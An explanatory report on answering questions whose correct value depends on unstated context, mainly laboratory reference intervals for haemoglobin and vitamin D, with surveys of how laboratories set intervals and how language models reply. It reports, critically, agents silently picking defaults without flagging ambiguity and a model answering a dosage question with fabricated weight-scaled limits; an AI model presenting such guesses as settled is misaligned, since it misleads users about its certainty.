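# How language models should answer questions whose correct value depends on unstated context

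## What it means for an answer to depend on unstated context

Some questions have no single correct answer until someone supplies a fact that the question leaves out. These questions are a problem for language models because a model can produce a fluent answer without that fact. For example, patients now ask chatbots what their blood test results mean, but *ChatGPT and reference intervals* (Meyer, Schömig and Streichert, 2025) points out that patients often leave out the normal ranges that go with them.

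This report uses two examples throughout. The first is "What is the normal range for haemoglobin?" Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Its "normal range", formally called a reference interval, is usually the central 95% of results from a defined group of healthy people tested by a given method. This interval varies between laboratory reports. In *Laboratory reference intervals influence referral patterns for hemoglobin abnormalities*, Ahmad, Chin-Yee and colleagues (2024) found seven different intervals for women on reports from Ontario, ranging from 110–147 grams per litre (g/L) to 120–160 g/L. A woman's result of 115 g/L would be normal on some of those reports and low on others.

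The other example is "My vitamin D is 25, is that low?" The answer depends on the unit, which the person did not give. Laboratories report vitamin D in nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) or nanomoles per litre (nmol/L), and 1 ng/mL equals 2.5 nmol/L. By the thresholds in *Vitamin D*, a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health, 25 ng/mL is adequate for most people, while 25 nmol/L is in the range associated with deficiency.

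### The answer as a function

The correct answer to a question like these depends on the question as asked and on its context, meaning every fact about the case that bears on the answer. The person asking states some of those facts, and the ones they leave out are the unstated context. From the question and the stated facts, a model can work out only a set of candidate answers, one for each plausible version of the missing facts. The question has a single answer only if the candidates are all the same.

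The World Health Organization has nearly written out f for one question, whether a person is anaemic (short of haemoglobin). WHO's *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024) starts from a cutoff of 130 g/L for men, 120 for women who are not pregnant, and 110 or 105 in pregnancy, depending on the trimester. Living at altitude raises the cutoff by 8 g/L between 1,000 and 1,499 metres and by 25 between 3,500 and 3,999. Smoking raises it by 3 to 6. So a non-smoking woman who is not pregnant and has a haemoglobin of 135 g/L is not anaemic at sea level, but she is at 3,600 metres, where her cutoff is 145. A model given only her haemoglobin level cannot tell whether she is anaemic.

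Outside medicine, too, the same question can have different correct answers depending on context it leaves out. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 95 °C in Denver, where the air pressure is lower. The legal age for buying alcohol is 18 in Britain and 21 in the United States. A British taxpayer could earn £12,500 before paying income tax in the tax year 2020–21, and £12,570 the year after. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimated that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard collection of real search queries, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks them.

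### Ambiguous, underspecified or unknown

A model may have no single answer to give because a fact is missing, because the question has two meanings, or because the model doesn't know the answer. Distinguishing these cases is useful because they need different fixes.

The question "What is a normal vitamin D level?" is ambiguous because it could refer to either of two substances that laboratories measure. One is 25-hydroxyvitamin D, which reflects how much of the vitamin a person has taken in or made from sunlight. The other is 1,25-dihydroxyvitamin D, the active hormone, which typically does not fall until deficiency is severe. A normal level of one is weak evidence about the other. Most people who ask mean 25-hydroxyvitamin D, whether or not they know the name, but the question is still ambiguous.

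The question "What is the normal range for haemoglobin in an adult?" is underspecified. Its meaning is clear, but the answer depends on the adult's sex and the laboratory, which the question doesn't specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates underspecification with a speaker who has three sisters and announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The listener understands every word but still does not know which city the speaker is going to.

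A model may also lack the fact it needs, which is a different problem from ambiguity or missing context. Suppose someone asks what lower limit a particular hospital laboratory currently prints for haemoglobin in women of 40 on a particular analyser. The question has one meaning and omits nothing, so if the model doesn't have the number, rewording the question would not help.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) locates the first two problems at different stages. A model first has to parse the words into a problem, with known quantities, rules connecting them and a target, and then has to solve it. Ambiguity arises at the parsing stage, when the same words yield several possible problems. Underspecification arises at the solving stage, when there is only one problem but it lacks a value needed to solve it. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know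 how many are left. The question is clear, but it can't be answered without knowing how many eggs Janet had at the start.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal account of missing variables on the same idea. It adds that ambiguity is easier to spot than an omitted fact, because the competing readings are present in the request, while nothing there points to the omitted fact. This seems only partly true of laboratory questions. Anyone who knows that vitamin D is reported in two units will notice at once that a bare "25" is missing its unit, but it is much easier to overlook that the name "vitamin D" can refer to two substances.

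Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use the words differently. They call a question underspecified if interpreting it requires further context. This covers both "What's the capital?", which doesn't name a country, and a question about "the Giants", which could mean the football team or the baseball team. Using a language model as a classifier, they found that such questions make up about 16% of a sample from TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, and 53% of another benchmark, FRAMES. These figures are rough, since the classifier matched the labels on only 77% of an expert-checked set. The researchers then had models rewrite the questions to include the missing context. On one benchmark of search queries, this raised the score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so the gain is an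 upper bound, but missing context apparently caused a good part of what looked like model error.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) also groups ambiguity with underspecification and distinguishes both from gaps in the model's knowledge, because the remedies differ. The model should ask for clarification or abstain when the problem is in the question, whereas gaps in its knowledge call for hedging, using a search tool or building a better model.

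The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Nahum and colleagues show that filling in the question several ways and checking whether the model's answers differ can mislead. A model that has learned only the ng/mL thresholds might answer "adequate" whichever unit it is given, so its answers agree even though the correct one depends on the unit. A model that is sensitive to phrasing might give different answers to two paraphrases of a complete question. They propose counting the distinct readings of the question instead of comparing answers. Across three benchmarks, this detected ambiguous inputs better than the best answer-based approach but still weakly, scoring 63.3 against 60.9 on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect detection 100.

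The vitamin D question is hard because it combines underspecification with ignorance. It is underspecified because the unit is missing. If the user then says the unit was ng/mL, some uncertainty remains. NIH counts 25 ng/mL as adequate, but acknowledges in the same fact sheet that researchers have not definitively identified the levels associated with deficiency, and that the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, has set no thresholds. Assays (the methods and equipment laboratories use to measure a substance) also differ enough that a result can be falsely low or falsely high. Most of this ignorance is shared by the whole field, so a better model would not remove it. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) separates questions that more context would settle from questions that would stay unanswerable whatever the user added, and "is 25 low?" is partly both. A model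 that asks for the unit but then presents its verdict as settled science has addressed the underspecification and ignored the remaining uncertainty.

### When a missing fact matters

Every question leaves out some context, and most omissions are harmless. A missing fact matters only if some plausible value of it would change the answer or what the user does next.

A vitamin D result of 8 is in the deficient range whether the unit is ng/mL or nmol/L, so the model can say so without knowing the unit. For haemoglobin, measured at sea level in a non-smoker, the need for context depends on the result. At 125 g/L, a man is anaemic by the WHO cutoffs and a woman is not, so the model needs to know the patient's sex. At 75 g/L, every group in the guideline is anaemic, and a model that waited to learn the patient's sex before saying so would waste the time of someone who should see a doctor. Whether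 an omission matters also depends on exactly what the person wants to know. If the question is how severe the anaemia is, 75 g/L counts as severe in an adult who is not pregnant and as moderate in one who is.

The clause about what the user does next covers cases where the literal answer is the same in every context but the right advice differs. If someone asks whether a vitamin D level of 70 is low, the answer is no whether the unit is nmol/L or ng/mL. A level of 70 nmol/L is adequate, but 70 ng/mL is above 50 ng/mL, the level past which NIH reports links to potential harm, so a person who takes supplements might want to reconsider the dose. A bare "no" would be correct but could leave some people above that level worse off. According to the US CDC's *National Report on Biochemical Indicators of Diet and Nutrition* (2026), the share of Americans above it rose from under 1% in 2001–2002 to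 8% in 2021–2023.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of context affects real decisions. Ahmad and colleagues studied 251 electronic referrals to blood specialists for suspected anaemia. Women whose laboratory set the lower limit of normal haemoglobin at 120 g/L or above had an average haemoglobin of 109.1 g/L at referral, compared with 101.6 g/L for women whose laboratory set a lower limit. Men showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Only 17 women were in the low-limit group, and the comparison assumes that the laboratories serve similar patients. Still, the gap is what one would expect if clinicians refer patients when the report marks a result as low, since that mark depends on the laboratory's limit.

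A model may be right to answer without a missing fact in one turn and still need that fact in the next. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the tallest building in the world, which may be the same building whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. A model can then name the building without knowing which measure the user means, but it needs to know if the user goes on to ask for the height, because the two measures give different heights. Similarly, a model can judge a vitamin D level of 8 without knowing the unit, but it could need the unit later to say how far the level has to rise.

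### The possible responses

If the model can find the missing fact, for instance in a laboratory report the user has uploaded, it can answer directly. Otherwise it has six basic options, shown here as replies to "My vitamin D is 25, is that low?"

| Response | Sample reply |
| --- | --- |
| Silent default | "No, 25 is enough for most people." |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming your laboratory reports in ng/mL, 25 is enough for most people." |
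| Range with a caveat | "Levels from 20 to 50 ng/mL are adequate for most people, but units and methods differ between laboratories." |
| Case-by-case answer | "If the unit is ng/mL, 25 is enough for most people; if it is nmol/L, 25 is low and suggests a risk of deficiency." |
| Clarifying question | "Which unit does your report show next to the 25, ng/mL or nmol/L?" |
| Refusal | "I can't tell you whether 25 is low without knowing the unit." |

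A silent default and a stated assumption can rest on the same guess, but stating the assumption lets the user catch it if it's wrong. *Answering the Wrong Question* treats an answer based on a silent default as a reply to a different question from the one the user asked. This fits the function view, in which the model has picked a value for m, computed f correctly for that value, and presented the result as the answer to the original q.

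Models also choose defaults silently when they act on a user's behalf. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether such agents know when not to act, describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose the year 2020 without acknowledging any ambiguity. In five other cases, the instruction depended on a verb with more than one practical meaning, such as "finalize", and no model raised the issue with the user. Some of these ended well because the model happened to pick the less risky meaning, which the study calls "safety-by-luck".

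Lucky guesses like this are common enough to make guessing look like an acceptable strategy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave a mid-sized open model multiple-choice medical cases with most of the patient's details withheld, and did not let it ask questions. It chose correctly 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full details. Anyone who scored only the final answers would often credit the model with knowing details it never had.

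Some refusals are more useful than others. Meyer and colleagues quote a ChatGPT reply that declined to give a range for an enzyme called ACE, explained that the limits depend on the assay and the laboratory, and referred the user to the laboratory's own figures. That is much more useful than just "consult your doctor". A company can also stop its product from answering, as Google did when it withdrew its AI-written summaries for some searches about liver tests.

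Replies often combine options, such as a case-by-case answer that ends by asking for the unit, and researchers do not always count the options separately. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs graders to count a reply to an ambiguous question as an "abstention" if it recognises the ambiguity and acknowledges the uncertainty, and as a non-abstention if it gives a single answer without a disclaimer. By that standard, the case-by-case reply in the table is an abstention, although it tells the user everything they need. A model can therefore have a high abstention rate because it refuses often, or because it answers nearly everything and acknowledges what it doesn't know.

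## How laboratories set reference intervals and why they differ

Each laboratory is responsible for the reference intervals it prints, so a model has no single official answer to "What is the normal range for haemoglobin?" Laboratories share a procedure for setting these intervals, but two that follow it carefully can still print different ones. *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010), known as EP28, is the standard account of the procedure. It is published by the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a non-profit body that writes standards for medical laboratories. A working group under Gary Horowitz wrote this third edition. CLSI reaffirmed it without changes in April 2020 and had listed no newer edition in its catalogue by June 2026.

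### Measuring healthy people

In the full procedure, the laboratory first reads the literature and lists everything known to change the test's result, from medicines to the time of day. It then decides which of these factors should exclude a volunteer and which should put the volunteer in a separate group with its own interval. Recent illness, prescription drugs and obesity are typical grounds for exclusion, while age and sex are the usual grounds for separate groups. Some factors can be grounds for either. For example, a general laboratory may exclude pregnant women, while one that serves obstetricians may give each trimester its own interval.

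Laboratories then screen the volunteers with a questionnaire. The first question on CLSI's sample form is whether they consider themselves healthy, and later questions cover medicines, smoking, alcohol, diet and hospital stays. According to the guideline, health has no universal definition, so each laboratory has to choose its own criteria and write them down. The guideline also states that young, healthy adults are not always the right comparison, because an interval from people their own age may serve older patients better. But some changes with age may be signs of poor health, so laboratories can also differ on when to use age-specific intervals.

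Next, the laboratory takes blood from the volunteers and handles it as it would a patient's. Meals, exercise, posture and how long the tourniquet stays on can change a result. In an article for the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), Dustin Bunch, an assistant director of clinical chemistry at a children's hospital, describes a chromium study in which staff drew seven tubes from each volunteer and used the last one, after the earlier tubes had washed out the chromium that comes off a steel needle. Patients usually gave a single tube, so their results ran higher than the new interval would suggest, although nothing was wrong with them.

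CLSI recommends measuring at least 120 people in each group. The preferred calculation uses only the ranks of their results, so it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. To separate two percentiles that are P percentage points apart, this method needs at least 100/P − 1 people. The limits of a central 95% interval are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, each 2.5 points from an end of the percentile scale, so the minimum is 100/2.5 − 1 = 39. But with 39 people, the limits would be the lowest and highest results, and one unusual result could change either limit substantially. With 120, the laboratory can also calculate a 90% confidence interval for each limit.

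The two ranks are 0.025 × (n + 1) and 0.975 × (n + 1), where n is the number of people. For 120 people these come to 3.025 and 117.975, so the limits are the 3rd and 118th results from lowest to highest. CLSI works through an example with 120 female and 120 male medical students at the University of Virginia, tested in 1987 and 1988. For ALT, a liver enzyme, the women's interval was 6 to 46 units per litre (U/L).

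That upper limit of 46 was one student's result. The next result below hers was 39, so the limit would have been 39 if a student with a more typical level had taken her place. The 90% confidence interval for the limit runs from the 114th result (36 U/L) to the 120th (65 U/L). CLSI cites a recommendation that this width be less than a fifth of the width of the reference interval, but here it is nearly three quarters. CLSI's remedy is to test more people, and it mentions a proposal for up to 700 when results are as lopsided as these can be. Calcium results are much more symmetrical, and 120 people gave far tighter limits.

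Even two laboratories with the same equipment and the same kind of volunteers would print somewhat different reference intervals because they tested different people. A model couldn't predict that part of the difference from any information about the patient, so it would need the interval printed on the report.

Even a perfectly measured interval excludes 5% of healthy people by design. If a healthy person has 20 tests and the results are independent, the chance that all of them fall inside their intervals is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one is marked low or high is 64%. Results from one blood sample tend to be somewhat correlated, so the true figure is probably lower, but a single mark on a long report is still weak evidence of illness.

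### One interval or two

After measuring the volunteers, a laboratory may find that men and women differ. CLSI describes a test by the statisticians Harris and Boyd for deciding whether the difference justifies separate intervals. It divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

z = |x̄₁ − x̄₂| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is a group's average, s is its standard deviation and n is its size. With 120 people in each group, a z above 3 favours separate intervals. Among the Virginia students, z was 5.94 for calcium and 7.23 for ALT (calculated from logarithms because the results were skewed), so both tests easily met the criterion for separate intervals.

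But under the guideline, separate ALT intervals for men and women are useful for diagnosis, while a laboratory may print one calcium interval for everyone because the difference between the sexes may be too small to affect treatment. The women's calcium interval was 8.9 to 10.2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the combined interval was 9.1 to 10.3. A woman with a calcium level of 9.0 mg/dL would therefore be normal at a laboratory that separates the sexes and low at one that combines them, even if both laboratories had used data from these same 240 students.

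The test compares averages, but a reference interval depends on the extremes, so two groups with the same average can have quite different limits if one is more spread out. Harris and Boyd themselves warned that interpretation suffers when more than 4% of a group falls beyond one of the shared limits, instead of the intended 2.5%. CLSI says no available method seems ideal for more than two groups.

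### Using patients' records instead

Recruiting 120 healthy people for every age group and sex is expensive, and for small children it is often impractical. Many laboratories already have thousands of stored patient results, and indirect methods estimate an interval from these. The methods assume that most people who have a test get normal results, and use statistics to separate those results from the rest.

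CLSI's guideline calls intervals from indirect methods rough estimates at best and recommends direct sampling wherever possible. Opinion has since become somewhat more favourable. Jones, Haeckel and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect methods for reference interval determination*, reviewed these methods for a committee of the IFCC, the international federation of clinical chemistry, and Bunch considers them useful for many tests. Stored results come from the patients the laboratory serves, whereas volunteers are often hospital or laboratory employees. Staff also collected the stored samples in the ordinary way, which would have avoided the chromium problem. Indirect methods work badly when doctors order a test mainly to confirm a disease they already suspect, because too few of the stored results are then from healthy people.

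*Determination of Reference Intervals for Serum Total Calcium*, a study of patients with enough vitamin D, shows how much the filtering matters. The researchers got an interval of 8.6 to 10.9 mg/dL from the selected patients over 19, and 7.2 to 10.2 mg/dL from unselected patients. An adult with a calcium of 8.0 would be low on the first interval and normal on the second. The unselected group presumably included many people whose calcium was low because they were ill.

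### Adopting another laboratory's interval

CLSI says that very few laboratories carry out their own studies to set reference intervals, and it urges them to concentrate on checking intervals that someone else has set, such as the equipment manufacturer. To do this, a laboratory usually tests 20 healthy local people and can adopt the interval if no more than two of them have results outside it.

Suppose the interval is exactly right for the local population, so that each healthy person has a 5% chance of falling outside. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of passing:

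| People outside, of 20 | If the interval excludes 5% | If it excludes 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35.8% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 28.5% |
| **Passes (0 to 2)** | **92.5%** | **67.7%** |

A correct interval passes about 92% of the time. An interval that marks 10% of healthy people as abnormal, instead of the intended 5%, still passes about 68% of the time.

The 2010 guideline also allows a second attempt. If three or four people have results outside the interval, the laboratory tests another 20 people and again allows up to two outside. This cuts the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct interval to just under 1%, but it raises the pass rate of the 10% interval to about 87%. CLSI later published a short companion, *Verification of Reference Intervals in the Medical Laboratory Implementation Guide* (Budd, 2022). Its flowchart has no second round, and a laboratory that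 finds more than two people with results outside the interval goes back to the main guideline.

The check also passes intervals that are too wide, because hardly anyone falls outside them. In CLSI's simulations, counting the people outside the limits never detected an upward shift of 5 U/L in ALT. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the new results with the original ones, detected it about 60% of the time, but a laboratory can use this test only if it has the original data. CLSI advises particular caution when none of the 20 people falls outside the limits.

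That advice bears on *Verification of the Canadian Laboratory Initiative on Paediatric Reference Intervals (CALIPER)*, a Croatian study that checked 51 Canadian intervals for children with 20 samples each. Forty-nine intervals passed at the first attempt and the other two at the second. But for 40 of the 51, no child's result fell outside the limits, whereas one would expect this for only about 18 if the intervals fitted exactly. Some of the intervals may therefore be too wide for these children and would miss some abnormal results. If the researchers followed the guideline, they replaced outliers, which would explain part of the excess but probably not all of it.

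If a laboratory changes its equipment but still serves the same patients, it may not need healthy volunteers to set new reference intervals. It can measure the same patient samples on the old and new equipment, fit a line to the pairs of results and use it to convert the old limits. In a CLSI example, the line is y = 1.57x − 0.832, where x is the old result and y the new one, so an interval of 50 to 150 becomes 78 to 235. A result of 160 would therefore be high on the old equipment but normal on the new.

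### What laboratories print

Friedberg, Souers and colleagues (2007), in *The origin of reference intervals*, asked 163 laboratories what intervals they used for seven common tests and how they had set them. About half had tested healthy people, and many of the others had adopted the manufacturer's interval. Higgins (2009), in *Reference intervals (2)*, reports that a quarter of the laboratories in the survey had no written policy for setting or updating intervals, and that one had not checked its intervals for at least 22 years.

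Higgins also tabulates the limits that the laboratories reported. Four of them show how much the answer to "is this normal?" depended on the laboratory:

| Limit | Lowest | Middle 80% | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calcium, lower limit (mg/dL) | 7.6 | 8.3–8.8 | 9.0 |
| Calcium, upper limit (mg/dL) | 9.6 | 10.1–10.5 | 10.8 |
| Haemoglobin in women, lower limit (g/dL) | 10.4 | 11.5–12.1 | 14.0 |
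| Haemoglobin in women, upper limit (g/dL) | 13.5 | 15.0–16.0 | 18.0 |

Every laboratory classified a calcium result between 9.0 and 9.6 mg/dL as normal, and one below 7.6 or above 10.8 as abnormal. The classification of any other calcium result depended, at least in principle, on the laboratory. No haemoglobin result for women was normal at every laboratory, because one laboratory's lower limit was above another's upper limit. Friedberg and colleagues point out that a woman's result of 13.8 g/dL (138 g/L) was low at one laboratory and high at another.

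The laboratories differed less in the middle of the table than in these extreme cases. At least 80% of them would have classed a woman's haemoglobin between 12.1 and 15.0 g/dL as normal. Only about 3% of all the intervals had a limit that was a statistical outlier, and the researchers could not link those intervals to any particular practice. A model that gives typical limits will therefore be roughly right for most people, and wrong mainly for those whose results are near a limit or who use an unusual laboratory. The survey is nearly twenty years old, but the Ontario intervals that Ahmad and colleagues collected more recently also differed by 10 g/L or more at both the lower and upper limits.

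The survey also found no statistical difference between the intervals of laboratories that had tested healthy people and those of laboratories that had not. This might mean that the manufacturers' intervals are good. But a test of 20 people misses most moderately wrong intervals, so it would probably change few decisions whether or not the intervals are good.

Regulation leaves the choice of interval to the laboratory. Under the US rules known as CLIA, a laboratory that uses an approved test unmodified must verify that the manufacturer's interval suits its own patients. Higgins quotes the 2007 edition of ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, as requiring laboratories to review their intervals periodically and whenever they change how they take or measure samples, though ISO has since revised the standard. *Laboratory policies and practices for thyroid function tests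 in Croatia* found that 91% of laboratories took their adult interval for TSH, a hormone that controls the thyroid, from the manufacturer, but only a third verified it before use, although ISO 15189 and the national professional body both require this. The laboratories also defined "normal" differently, with some printing the central 90% of healthy results and others the central 95% or 99%.

### Units

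Some laboratory reports differ only in their units. Laboratories in some countries report the mass of a substance per volume of blood, while those in others report the number of moles per volume. Converting between them requires only the weight of a mole of the substance. A mole of glucose weighs about 180 grams, so 1 millimole per litre (mmol/L) is about 180 milligrams per litre, or 18 mg/dL.

| Test | Conversion | Example |
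| --- | --- | --- |
| Glucose | 1 mmol/L = 18 mg/dL | 126 mg/dL = 7.0 mmol/L |
| Creatinine (a measure of kidney function) | 1 mg/dL = 88.4 µmol/L | 1.2 mg/dL = 106 µmol/L |
| Calcium | 1 mmol/L = 4.0 mg/dL | 10 mg/dL = 2.5 mmol/L |
| Vitamin D | 1 ng/mL = 2.5 nmol/L | 25 ng/mL = 62.5 nmol/L |

A missing unit is usually harmless when the conversion factor is large. A creatinine of 1.1 must be in mg/dL, because nobody has 1.1 µmol/L, and a creatinine of 95 must be in µmol/L. A model can work out the unit from the number and say so. A glucose of 30 is a dangerous exception because it is an emergency in either unit. At 30 mg/dL, glucose is far too low and sugar would help, but at 30 mmol/L (540 mg/dL) it is far too high and sugar would do harm.

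The unit of a vitamin D result is hard to infer from the number because the conversion factor of 2.5 is smaller than the normal spread between people, so the same number is believable in either unit. A number that is at least 20 but below 50, such as 25, is adequate in ng/mL but low in nmol/L, because adequacy starts at 20 ng/mL, or 50 nmol/L. A model therefore needs the unit to interpret results in this range, which are the ones people are most likely to ask about. A number below 20 is inadequate in either unit.

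### Assays

Two assays can give different numbers for the same blood sample, even in the same unit. Laboratory scientists address this in two ways. Standardisation ties every routine assay, through a chain of comparisons, to a reference method or material whose value is known very accurately, so all the assays should report the true amount. When no such reference exists, harmonisation makes assays agree with each other, for example by adjusting them until they give the same results on shared samples. The agreed number may not be the true one, but patients can compare results from different laboratories.

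Cholesterol is well standardised. CLSI says laboratories no longer need to set their own intervals for it and should instead make sure that their results match those of a certified reference laboratory. Calcium assays still differ, although calcium should be easy to standardise because it is a simple element with a reference method. In *Total serum calcium spike-recovery experiments to investigate bones of contention*, Davies, Marrington and colleagues added known amounts of calcium to pooled human serum and checked how much of it commercial assays measured. The differences between assays were large enough to raise questions about patient safety.

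Tumour markers and troponin, a heart-muscle protein that doctors measure to detect heart attacks, are much harder to standardise. Their assays use antibodies that bind to part of a large molecule, and different manufacturers' antibodies may bind to different parts. The molecule can also circulate in several forms. Each manufacturer's high-sensitivity troponin I assay therefore has its own upper limit, and it is hard to tell whether a result is raised without knowing which assay produced it. A model mostly needs the unit to interpret a cholesterol result, but for troponin it needs the name of the company that made the equipment, which few patients could provide and which may not be on the report.

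Laboratories that use the same manufacturer's assays can still have different reference intervals. *UK Reference Intervals for Parathyroid Hormone Using Abbott Methods* collected results from four sites in England for this hormone, which regulates calcium. All four used one company's assays. The researchers excluded people with poor kidney function or abnormal calcium, magnesium or vitamin D, which left 1,727. The upper limit was 11.5 picomoles per litre in Oxford and 15.8 in Birmingham, so a result of 14 would be high in Oxford but normal in Birmingham. At every site the limit was higher than the manufacturer's own. The Oxford group was younger, with a median age of 50 against 63, but the researchers found no significant differences by age or sex across the full data, so the cause is unclear. *National Survey of Adult and Pediatric Reference Intervals in Clinical Laboratories*, a Canadian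 survey by Adeli, Higgins and colleagues (2017), also starts from earlier findings of wide variation among laboratories that buy from the same manufacturer.

### Patients

Age, sex and pregnancy change what is normal for a person, whichever laboratory does the test. In the study of patients with enough vitamin D, the calcium interval was 7.8 to 11.3 mg/dL for babies up to 90 days old, 8.8 to 10.7 for children aged 4 to 11 and 8.6 to 10.9 for adults. A calcium of 8.0 is normal in a newborn but low at any later age. Among CLSI's medical students, an ALT of 50 U/L was above the upper limit for women (46) but below the upper limit for men (55).

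Pregnancy lowers haemoglobin, so WHO sets lower cutoffs for pregnant women. For other tests, a pregnant woman's report may not include a suitable interval. Almost none of the Croatian laboratories printed TSH intervals for the stages of pregnancy, and nearly half had no age-specific ones, in part because most manufacturers do not supply them. A model that follows the usual good advice to use the interval on the report would then compare a pregnant woman with people who are not pregnant. The model needs information about the pregnancy as well as the printed limits.

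There is less evidence that results differ by ancestry. CLSI says that few data document such differences for many, if not most, tests, though it gives creatinine as an example of a test whose results differ by race and notes regional differences in some proteins within Asia. Another well-known exception is the count of neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, which tends to be lower in people with the Duffy-null blood type. This type is common in people of African ancestry, so an interval drawn mostly from other groups can mark healthy people as abnormal. Knowing a person's Duffy blood type is more useful here than knowing their ancestry, which is only a rough guide to it.

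### When one number is right everywhere

A reference interval shows the range of results typical of healthy people, whereas a decision limit marks the point at which a result becomes dangerous or treatment would help. Experts set decision limits from evidence about what happens to people above and below them. CLSI's example is HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol. Large population studies link a level below 40 mg/dL with a higher risk of coronary heart disease and a level above 60 mg/dL with a lower one, and these limits don't depend on what is typical of healthy people in a given town.

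CLSI tells laboratories to report a decision limit instead of a reference interval wherever there is a national or international consensus on one, and never to print both, because readers would confuse them. In its sample report, sodium has a reference interval of 133 to 145 mmol/L, while total cholesterol has a decision limit of 5.17 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) and a note naming the US programme that recommended it.

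For a test like this, "What is a healthy level?" can have the same correct answer in every laboratory, and a model that replies "it depends on your laboratory" would be wrong or at least unhelpful. A shared answer holds only if assays agree, so decision limits depend on standardisation even more than reference intervals do. If a laboratory's cholesterol assay reads 10% high, a reference interval measured on the same assay will also be 10% high and the error will cancel out. A universal limit of 5.17 doesn't change with the assay, so too many people will be above it.

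Decision limits can also depend on the patient. LDL cholesterol has different limits for different clinical situations. WHO's cutoffs for anaemia apply whichever laboratory did the test, but they depend on sex, pregnancy, altitude and smoking.

Someone who asks "What is the normal range for haemoglobin?" wants a reference interval, and a full answer depends on the laboratory. If a person asks "My vitamin D is 25, is that low?", they want to know whether they have enough, so the relevant figure is a decision limit. A reference interval based on local people could mislead them, because in a place with little winter sun many apparently healthy people may be short of vitamin D, and the central 95% of their results would then include deficient levels.

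### Common and personalised intervals

If assays agree and populations are similar, laboratories have little reason to set separate intervals instead of sharing a common one. According to ADLM, a common interval requires a reference method for the test, routine assays traceable to that method, and a study at several centres under one protocol. The IFCC has run such studies worldwide for some tests, with acceptable results. CLSI supports the approach and suggests that each laboratory then only needs to check the common interval on its own patients.

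That last check can fail even for an interval that a whole country has agreed on. *Verification of harmonized reference intervals in Croatia* tested the country's shared intervals in two sets of samples. The calcium interval failed in both, and every result outside it was above the upper limit, which suggests that the limit was too low. The British common interval for calcium, from the Pathology Harmony project, passed on the same data, as did the manufacturer's. The Croatian intervals for ALP, a blood enzyme, also failed for men and for women under 50, because the lower limit was too high.

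Where common reference intervals work, a model does not need to know which laboratory ran the test. The seven haemoglobin intervals for women in Ontario would become one, though the model would still need the patient's sex and age and whether she was pregnant. For troponin and other tests without a common reference, the model would still need to know the laboratory until their assays gave comparable results.

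If a laboratory has one reference interval for ages 8 to 9 and another for ages 10 to 11, the same test result can go from normal to abnormal when a child turns ten. Continuous intervals avoid this jump by using an equation to calculate the limits from the child's exact age. ADLM reports that the main obstacle to using them is software, since laboratory and hospital record systems accept only fixed limits. A language model with a calculator could work out the limits if it had the equation and the child's date of birth.

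Personalised intervals compare patients with their own earlier results. For some tests, results vary much less from month to month in one person than they do between people, so a change can be large for that person and still stay within the population's interval. Suppose a woman's haemoglobin is usually about 145 g/L and is now 122. Both values are normal on the lowest and the highest of the Ontario intervals, so no laboratory using those intervals would flag the new result. But her haemoglobin has fallen by about a sixth, and her doctor would probably want to know why.

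A personalised interval would make her sex and the general population's spread matter much less, because her own past results already reflect them. But it needs several earlier results from when she was well, preferably from comparable assays. A model that has only the number 122 can't tell that anything has changed, even with the interval printed next to it.

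## What language models say when asked for a reference interval

When two laboratories print different intervals, the cause is usually something definite, such as their volunteers, equipment or units. A language model has none of this information when a user simply asks for a normal range, and it may give a different answer each time. To measure this variation, Meyer and colleagues sent 726,000 requests for reference intervals to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and compared the replies to identical requests.

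### The request

The researchers started from a German list of tests covering routine chemistry, blood counts, antibodies, drug levels and tumour markers. For each test, they asked for the lower and upper reference values in a particular type of sample for a 30-year-old man or woman, 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg. They specified in the prompt that the output "should only include the lower and upper reference limit with the unit", separated by semicolons. For haemoglobin in a woman, a correctly formatted reply might be "120;160;g/L".

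They sent each request 100 times per session, in two sessions a day for five days. Each test therefore required 6,000 requests (100 × 2 sexes × 10 sessions × 3 models).

The prompt left out the laboratory, the assay, the country and the unit. It also seems to have omitted the sample type for some tests, because a reply about total protein refers to "Plasma, Serum, or Whole Blood". Total protein is slightly higher in plasma than in serum because plasma contains fibrinogen, a clotting protein that serum lacks.

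The prompt did include height and weight, which laboratories rarely use to choose an interval, and these sometimes made the answer worse. In one reply about ciclosporin, a drug that prevents organ rejection, the model started with a sensible range of 50–200 ng/mL, then multiplied both limits by the patient's weight of 70 kg and answered 3,500 to 14,000. Healthy people have no ciclosporin in their blood, so the drug has a target range for patients who take it but no reference interval, which makes it an odd choice for this question.

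### The coefficient of variation

To measure how much the replies varied, the researchers used the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

CV = (s / x̄) × 100%

Suppose a model answers the same question five times about bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in some liver diseases, and gives these limits in mg/dL:

| Reply | Lower limit | Upper limit |
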